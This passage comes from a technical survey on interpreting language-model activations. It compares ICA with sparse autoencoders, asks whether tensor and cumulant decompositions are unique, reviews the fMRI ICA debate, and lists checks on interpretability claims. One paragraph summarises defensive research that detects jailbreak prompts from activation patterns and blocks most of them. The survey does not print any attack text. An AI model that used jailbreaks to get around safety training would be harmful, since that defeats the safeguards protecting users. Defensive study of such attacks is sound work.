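The second expert had seen the first label, though, so the two judgements were not independent. The audit also did not apply the same procedure to SAE features, principal components or random directions, so it does not show how much of the success is due to ICA.

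The components that were hard to interpret were mostly close to Gaussian. Of the 150 components, ten had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, and nine of those had a low-confidence label or none. This fits the theory. When more than one source is Gaussian, the directions of the Gaussian sources can't be determined, and nearly Gaussian sources are hard to separate with limited data. A full set of d components may therefore include some directions that are well determined and others that are largely arbitrary.

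In Qwen's token embeddings, "king" and "queen" were both strong on a component labelled "royal". "Queen" was also strong on "woman, female" and "letter Q". The strongest components of "king" included "letter K" but no male counterpart to "woman, female", so the two words are less symmetrical here than in the familiar analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen".

### Probing and intervention

Liu and Han also compared ICA with other methods on two tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs. The first, sparse probing, measures how well a few features can classify a text, such as by whether a news article is about world affairs. The benchmark picks the k features that best separate the two classes in the training data and trains a linear classifier on those alone. Because an ICA component can be positive or negative, Liu and Han treated its two sides as separate features.

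Averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs. It consistently did better than PCA and ITDA, another method that builds a dictionary with little training. On one Gemma layer, it also outperformed smaller versions of an SAE with a nested dictionary. When ICA keeps all d components, its lead over PCA again comes mainly from the choice of axes.

In the second test, targeted probe perturbation, the benchmark trains a classifier for each class, removes the N features most associated with one class, and measures how far each classifier's score falls. Ideally, only the score for the chosen class falls. ICA did better than the public SAEs when N was small or moderate, but the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it at larger N. Dictionary size partly explains this, because removing 100 features removes 13% of a full set of 768 ICA components but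 only 0.6% of an SAE with 16,000 features.

Liu and Han caution that the second test is sensitive to its settings and should not be interpreted alone. It also measures effects on classifiers that the researchers trained, not on the text the model produces. In their survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether ICA is mainly a simple baseline or a method with considerable unused potential.

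### Do ICA and SAEs find the same directions?

If both methods had found the unique dictionary, their directions should agree. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE decoder direction with the largest absolute cosine similarity to it. The table gives the lowest, median and highest of these similarities among the 50 audited components of each model.

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
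|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The typical match, with a cosine of 0.43, is far better than chance. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction's best match among 16,000 others would have a cosine of about 0.09. But a cosine of 0.43 is still an angle of about 65°, and Paulo and Belrose's standard for a shared component is a cosine of at least 0.7. The median component does not meet that standard, and neither does the best match in Qwen's sample.

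Liu and Han also checked whether the nearest SAE feature was active on the token where the ICA component was strongest. In their nine examples, it was active for the median and highest matches and inactive for the lowest. In a passage about a bank, several ICA components from GPT-2 stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", whereas SAE features mostly peaked at one token or a short span.

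Superposition is one possible reason for the disagreement. FastICA returns at most d components and keeps them perpendicular after whitening, so if there are more than d sources, some components would be mixtures even if the sources were independent. SAEs do not have these limits, but their directions depend partly on the random seed, so they are not a reliable standard for judging ICA.

### Would a second fit find the same components?

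*ICA Lens* leaves open whether ICA recovers the same components from different samples. Liu and Han fitted ICA to GPT-2 activation samples of different sizes, but they compared how many layers converged rather than the components themselves. They call a component stable if it stopped changing within a single run. Even a component with a clear label may not recur, since Paulo and Belrose found many interpretable SAE features that did not reappear when training started from another seed.

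*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) provides the best available evidence on neural text models. It covers models that turn a whole text into one vector, and reports that ICA fitted from eight random starting points for each combination of model and dataset was highly stable on average. One component of particular interest had nearly the same measuring weights in every run.

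Different starting points test only whether the optimiser reliably finds the same solution for one dataset. To test whether the solution would survive a change of data, one could fit ICA to two separate samples of a million activations and match the components. By the earlier rule of thumb, a million activations is a small sample, only 1.7 times d² for GPT-2 and about a fifth of d² for Gemma. But that rule is for moderately skewed sources. Very sparse features should be easier to recover, so the components with the highest kurtosis seem most likely to reappear.

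### Cumulants measured without finding features

In *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion*, Viswanathan and Park (2025) measured higher cumulants directly, but for a model's predictions rather than its activations. At each layer of GPT-2 Large, they converted the activation at every token into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and converted the logits into probabilities. They then drew a next token at random from these probabilities and recorded how far its logit was from a central value for the whole prompt. The cumulants of this number describe the spread, asymmetry and tails of the predictions.

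On ordinary text, the cumulants above order two rose through the middle layers, levelled off and fell slightly near the last layer. When Viswanathan and Park shuffled the words, these cumulants stayed near zero, although the second cumulant was about the same as for unshuffled text. In the smaller model Pythia-160M, all the cumulants grew during training and then levelled off. Mathematical prompts had lower second and third cumulants than ordinary web text, and higher sixth and seventh cumulants in the middle layers.

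The contrast with shuffled text suggests that higher cumulants capture structure that the variance misses. But each measured cumulant is a single number per layer, which cannot be decomposed into directions. Many different dictionaries could produce the same values, so these measurements do not help identify features.

### Has anyone decomposed a cumulant tensor?

The closest published example decomposes a different kind of tensor. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) studied prompts designed to get around a model's safety training (jailbreaks). For each layer, they stacked the activations from many prompts into an array indexed by prompt, token position and activation coordinate, and computed its CP decomposition. Each term has the form p⊗q⊗a, where p gives its strength in each prompt, q its profile over token positions, and a its direction in activation space.

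Kruskal's theorem also applies to this array, so a decomposition into few enough terms could be unique. However, each term must have the same profile over positions in every prompt, apart from its overall strength. A feature that responds to a particular word would not fit, because the word can appear at different positions in different prompts. Averages over tokens, such as moments and cumulants, do not have this restriction.

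Kadali and Papalexakis used the prompt strengths p to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, and the decomposition to choose which layers to skip while the model was running. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed, the method blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. It can do this even if its directions are not unique.

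The distinct entries of GPT-2 Small's third cumulant would take up only 0.3 GB, so storage does not explain why no one has tried decomposing it directly for a small model. An easier first step would be to repeat Oyama and colleagues' measurement on language-model activations. Liu and Han have released their fitted components, so other researchers could check how far the components' mixed third and fourth cumulants are from zero.

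## Does a unique decomposition show that the features are meaningful or used by the network?

Each uniqueness theorem shows that if the activations follow a certain model, only one dictionary fits them. To conclude that this dictionary contains the network's features, we also have to know that the activations do follow the model, that their structure comes from the network as well as the text, that people can say what the dictionary's directions stand for, and that later layers depend on those directions. Any of these conditions can fail while the decomposition stays unique.

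### A unique answer from the wrong model

Suppose a network represents one quantity t, such as temperature, along a curve in a plane. Let t vary uniformly between −1 and 1, and let the activation be (t, t² − ⅓). There is one cause here, and no pair of independent sources. The third cumulant has the entries

κ₁₁₁ = 0, κ₁₁₂ = 4/45, κ₁₂₂ = 0, κ₂₂₂ = 16/945.

Kruskal's theorem applies, so this tensor has exactly one decomposition into two terms. Their directions are (1, 0.44) and (−1, 0.44), which point roughly towards the two ends of the curve. A researcher who read the texts with the highest values on each direction would probably label the directions "hot" and "cold". New data would give the same directions, and the labels would predict which new texts score highest.

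The fourth cumulant reveals the mistake. Two independent sources along these directions would make κ₁₁₂₂ equal to 0.19 times κ₁₁₁₁, so the two entries would have the same sign, but κ₁₁₁₁ is −0.133 and κ₁₁₂₂ is +0.017. The mistake was harder to detect in the animal–dog example, because the wrong dictionary gave the right activation on every input.

### What the text contributes

Moments are averages over a sample of text, and some of their structure may come from the text alone. Suppose the input to a layer is u = Bs, where the sources s are independent and non-Gaussian, and the layer multiplies u by a random invertible matrix W. Its activations are

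x = Wu = (WB)s.

If B is also square and invertible, then by Comon's theorem the activations determine WB uniquely. The recovered sources are exactly those of the input, even though the layer is untrained. Real layers are not linear, but the same can happen to some extent in any untrained network that preserves information about its input.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects evidence that analyses can find apparently meaningful features in untrained networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon in a brain scanner photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The 2025 paper reports a similar test on BERT, a language model, with random weights. Several principal components of its activations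 correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold. A correction for multiple comparisons should remove those correlations. However, a simple classifier trained on the same activations also predicted whether reviews were positive with some success, presumably because random weights preserve some information about which words a review contains. The paper also cites a study in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers.

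The choice of text also limits which features a decomposition can separate. If sentiment and topic always change together in the sample, no decomposition can give each its own direction, even if the network would treat them separately on other text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, so that only a magnet can show which one is magnetised.

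### Structure that the network does not use

Two networks can be identical up to some layer and have different weights after it. On any text, they have the same activations at that layer, and therefore the same moments of every order and the same decomposition. Suppose the next layer of the first network responds to movement along a feature direction a₂, but every weight vector in the next layer of the second is perpendicular to a₂. If the layers are connected only in sequence, the second network cannot use this feature. Since all statistics of the activations at that layer are the same in both networks, no theorem about those statistics can establish that a network uses a feature.

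Joshi and colleagues relate this to Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung concerns association, such as whether a direction's activity predicts refusals. The middle rung concerns intervention, such as whether changing the activity changes how often the model refuses. The highest rung concerns counterfactuals, such as whether the model would have refused a particular prompt if the activity had been different. Evidence from one rung does not establish claims on a higher one. A decomposition of moments belongs on the lowest rung, even if it is unique.

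Papers often blur these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence for them. That estimate is partly a matter of interpretation. Few papers define the quantity they claim to measure, so the researchers had to infer the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates".

### The dispute over ICA in brain imaging

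Neuroscientists have argued about what a successful decomposition proves. Functional MRI records blood flow in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers describe a scan as a sum of spatial patterns, each with its own time course, and often use ICA to find patterns that are as independent as possible across voxels. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) asked whether independence was the reason ICA worked.

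They simulated pairs of patterns on a 100 × 100 grid, each with higher values inside a rectangle. The two patterns were independent if the rectangles overlapped exactly as much as chance would predict. FastICA and InfoMax, the two most widely used algorithms, failed on one independent pair. Both succeeded when the researchers moved one rectangle away from the other, which made the patterns dependent but left the distribution of values in each unchanged. When the rectangles covered only 4% and 5% of the grid, both algorithms worked regardless of the overlap.

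Daubechies and colleagues found similar evidence in an experiment with three volunteers, who were shown two flickering wedges, each covering a third of a disc. In one condition the wedges overlapped by a third of their own area, which should make the brain's responses to them independent within the region that responds to the disc. The algorithms were little more accurate in this condition than in the others. Their accuracy usually improved when the analysis included more of the brain, so that each response filled a smaller share of the voxels. Daubechies and colleagues concluded that the algorithms succeed because the patterns are sparse.

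In *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) explained the failures differently. An ICA source includes the background as well as the active rectangle. In the failed cases, the excess kurtosis of the whole source was between about 0 and 0.26, and its distribution had two peaks. FastICA and InfoMax, as used in the simulations, suit distributions with one peak and heavy tails. A more flexible ICA algorithm separated the independent sources at all four rectangle sizes tested.

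They also found that FastICA did best with a very large rectangle, when the source was least sparse and its excess kurtosis was 5.6. This is weaker evidence against sparsity than it first appears, because a source that is active almost everywhere is sparse if we measure from its usual value instead of from the background. Calhoun and colleagues show that the degree of sparsity depends on this choice.

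Xie, Douglas and colleagues later used 304 brain scans from 51 people to predict whether a person was watching a video, listening to an audio cue or resting (*Decoding the Encoding of Functional Brain Networks*). Features from one sparse-coding method consistently predicted this better than those from four kinds of ICA, including the flexible algorithm from the 2013 reply. Better prediction does not establish that the sparse patterns are the brain's real components.

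The dispute matters for language models because sparse features are also strongly non-Gaussian, so ICA may find them even when they are dependent. Interpretable ICA components are therefore poor evidence that the features are independent. If sparsity explains ICA's success, the relevant guarantees are those for sparse dictionaries, which require far more data.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

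Interventions provide evidence that a network uses a feature, but they do not guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to enumerate the possibilities. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They first looked for *circuits*, subsets of neurons and connections that reproduce the behaviour on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. The neurons of each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways.

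They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables. They tested each group causally, by giving its neurons the values they would have on another input and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different placements of their variables among the neurons. Across networks with other sizes and starting weights, fewer than 2% had exactly one such placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

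These were toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) provides some evidence from a real language model. It searched GPT-2 Small for the circuit behind one task, working out which person in a sentence receives something. The search used 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published work, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers it mainly used. The statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers and the second most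 common to late layers. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the circuits still carried some information.

A unique dictionary could reduce this variation by fixing the directions researchers use to build their explanations. But it would not determine which features belong to a circuit or what computation those features perform.

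### Interpretability as statistical inference

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general way to state such problems, in which a researcher specifies the questions an explanation has to answer, the allowed explanations, and how to measure errors. The task is identifiable if only one allowed explanation has the smallest expected error, ignoring harmless changes such as reordering. For a third-order decomposition, the questions could be the entries of the third cumulant, and the allowed explanations could be sums of at most n rank-one terms.

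The paper lists four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

- *Estimation error:* the result depends on the sample, the random seed or other choices in the analysis.
- *Misspecification:* even the best allowed explanation fits poorly.
- *Non-identifiability:* incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *A mismatch between measurement and claim:* for example, someone predicts a concept from the activations and concludes that the network computes with it.

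A uniqueness theorem shows only that the decomposition is identifiable from the chosen statistics. In the curve example, two terms fit the third cumulant perfectly, so the misspecification can be detected only by including the fourth cumulant. Restricting the allowed explanations can also make the answer unique, even if the restriction is false. Independence is such a restriction, so it needs separate evidence.

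### Why uniqueness still matters

A non-unique decomposition gives weaker support for claims about individual features. Joshi and colleagues argue that a label such as "speech" has no stable meaning if another equally good solution mixes speech with music. Mixing also affects experiments on features. Suppose we replace the features cat and car with the mixed features cat + car and cat − car. On an input with a cat and no car, the activation is the cat direction c. Removing the "cat + car" feature leaves ½(c − k), where k is the car direction. The network would then receive a weaker cat signal and a negative car signal, so we would learn little from its response about how it uses either concept. Unless something rules out the mixed dictionary, we cannot know whether an experiment on one feature has this problem.

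*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that recovering the algorithm a network really implements requires identifiability. Uniqueness also makes failure easier to interpret. If a method should give one answer under stated conditions but two careful runs disagree, then a condition is false, the data are insufficient or the search has failed. Without a uniqueness result, the runs might disagree only because several answers are equally good.

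However, a decomposition can be useful without being unique. A linear classifier that uses all the features performs equally well after any invertible mixing of them, because its weights can change to compensate. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require only the right subspace for a concept, while editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual direction. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. If the goal is prediction or control, it may not matter which of two equally good explanations we use.

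A classifier based on the features of an untrained network may also do surprisingly well. A good score is therefore little evidence that a trained network's features are useful unless it is compared with the score from an untrained network.

### Checks on a decomposition

Most of the following checks can reuse stored activations. They remain to be done for cumulant tensors of language models.

One check is to fit the decomposition separately to two random halves of the documents and compare the directions. If they differ, one half can be refitted from several random starts. If the results vary between starts, that suggests a search problem or several equally good answers. If they don't, the sample is probably too small. Comparing fits to different kinds of text, such as news and computer code, tests how far the answer depends on the text. Even if all these fits agree, the model could still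 be wrong, as the curve example shows.

Researchers can test a decomposition method by planting a known direction in the activations. They choose a random vector b and a random on/off source r that is independent of the text, then add rb to the stored activations before any other processing. This changes the fourth cumulant by exactly κ₄(r) b⊗b⊗b⊗b, so a correct decomposition should now include b. If the method fails to recover b, it can also miss real features of similar frequency and strength, so their absence from the results isn't evidence that the network lacks them. Repeating the test at several frequencies and strengths gives a detection limit. Recovering independent sources doesn't guarantee that the method can recover dependent ones, but researchers can also plant correlated pairs and measure how far the recovered directions move.

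A Gaussian surrogate test runs the same method on an equal number of artificial activations, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. The true cumulants of this distribution above order two are zero, so any components the method finds come from sampling noise or from the method itself. If the real components are no more non-Gaussian or reproducible than the artificial ones, there is no evidence of higher-order structure.

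A stricter surrogate keeps the length of every whitened activation and randomises only its direction. The resulting data can have heavy tails, but after whitening they have the same kurtosis in every direction. If the real data show more structure than the Gaussian surrogate but no more than this one, the apparent structure may come from activations varying in overall size.

To test whether the components reflect training, researchers can run the same text through a network with the same design but random weights, and repeat the whole analysis, including the labelling. If the components are as reproducible and as easy to label as those from the trained network, those properties are not evidence of anything the network learned. Twenty random networks are enough for a test at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is 1/21. Reproducibility may distinguish trained networks from random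 ones better than labels do, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for SAEs. Repeating the *ICA Lens* audits on an untrained GPT-2 would show how many of the paper's labels depend on training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends randomly rotating the activations as a control. This control is uninformative for ICA because rotating the activations rotates every recovered direction in the same way and leaves the sources unchanged, so the labels would be the same too.

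**Agreement between third and fourth order.** One test is whether the directions recovered from the third cumulant also account for the fourth. The curve example fails this test. A disagreement larger than sampling error means that the sources are not independent, that the activations are not a linear sum of them, or that the third cumulant missed some sources because their distributions are symmetric. The directions may still be right. For instance, sources that share a random scale have mixed entries such as κ₁₁₂₂ in the fourth cumulant even when the third cumulant gives the correct dictionary.

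An intervention can test whether the network uses a feature by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation during a run and observing the output. The added direction has to be the feature's own, not the direction used to measure the feature. In the earlier example with a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1), adding a₁ raises s₁ by 1 and leaves s₂ unchanged, while adding the direction that measures s₁, (1, −1), raises s₁ by 2 and lowers s₂ by 1.

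If changing a feature affects the output no more than similar-sized changes in random directions, the test gives no evidence that the network uses the feature. The network may still use it, because other parts can compensate for the change, especially when researchers remove the feature. If the output changes in the predicted way, the direction gives some control over the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues stress that this does not show that the direction is the mechanism the network normally uses, since other directions may have the same effect. To test whether the behaviour also depends on the feature, researchers can remove it as well as add it.

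### Uniqueness of a network's weights

Tensor decompositions can also answer a different question: does the function a network computes determine its weights? Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, study networks that raise the input of each hidden neuron to a power r. With one hidden layer of n neurons and no added constants, the output is

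f(x) = v₁(u₁·x)ʳ + … + vₙ(uₙ·x)ʳ,

where x is now the network's input, uⱼ lists the weights into neuron j, and vⱼ lists the weights out of it. The coefficients of this polynomial form a tensor of order r + 1 with terms vⱼ⊗uⱼ⊗…⊗uⱼ. If the incoming weights have Kruskal rank k_u and the outgoing weights k_v, Kruskal's condition is r k_u + k_v ≥ 2n + r, which we can rewrite as

r ≥ (2n − k_v)/(k_u − 1).

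With three inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, the right side is 2 for almost all weights, so squaring is enough. The function then determines both weight matrices, apart from the order and scale of the neurons. With 768 inputs and outputs and 3,072 hidden neurons, as in the feedforward layers of GPT-2 Small, the right side is just over 7, so the condition requires eighth powers. Usevich and colleagues note that stronger theorems could improve this bound. They also prove that if every pair of neighbouring layers in a deep polynomial network meets a similar but somewhat stricter condition, the network almost always has only finitely many possible sets of weights, apart from order and scale.

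These results concern the function the network computes, so they avoid two problems with activation moments. The decomposition doesn't depend on a sample of text, because a polynomial's values in any small region determine it everywhere. And every neuron with nonzero incoming and outgoing weights contributes to the function. However, language models do not use pure powers as activation functions, and the theorems exclude special weights that training might produce, such as proportional incoming weights for two neurons.

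A unique set of weights also doesn't show what the neurons mean. A neuron can respond to several unrelated things even if no other network of the same shape computes the same function. Méloux and colleagues knew every weight in their networks and still found many explanations of what the networks were doing.

The type of decomposition also affects uniqueness for weights. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, contrast CP decompositions with tensor trains, which engineers use to compress weights and which are not unique. A tensor train writes a large tensor as a chain of small ones. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two neighbouring small tensors changes both of them but not the large tensor, so the individual entries of the small tensors have no fixed meaning.

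### Claims and the evidence they need

The table orders claims roughly from weakest to strongest, but a later claim can hold when an earlier one fails. For example, an intervention can show that a network depends on a direction even if the dictionary containing that direction is not unique.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| These directions summarise the activations in this sample. | A good fit to the moments of held-out documents |
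| The activations have structure beyond their covariance. | Clearly stronger results than on Gaussian surrogates, and on surrogates with matched lengths if the claim concerns particular directions |
| The method gives a reproducible answer. | Agreement between random starts and between separate samples |
| No other dictionary of this size fits, if the model is right. | A uniqueness theorem whose conditions hold with a margin, and enough data to estimate the tensor accurately |
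| These directions generated the activations on this text. | Direct tests of the model's assumptions, including agreement between cumulant orders, and reasons to reject other models that fit equally well |
| The features reflect what the network learned. | Similar directions on different kinds of text, and clear differences from untrained networks |
| The features mean what their labels say. | Correct predictions on new text by people or models that did not choose the labels, compared with the same test on control directions |
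| The network uses a feature. | Specific, predicted changes in output when researchers raise and lower it, compared with control directions |
| This feature is the mechanism behind a behaviour. | Evidence that the behaviour would have been different without it on particular inputs, and tests that rule out other mechanisms |
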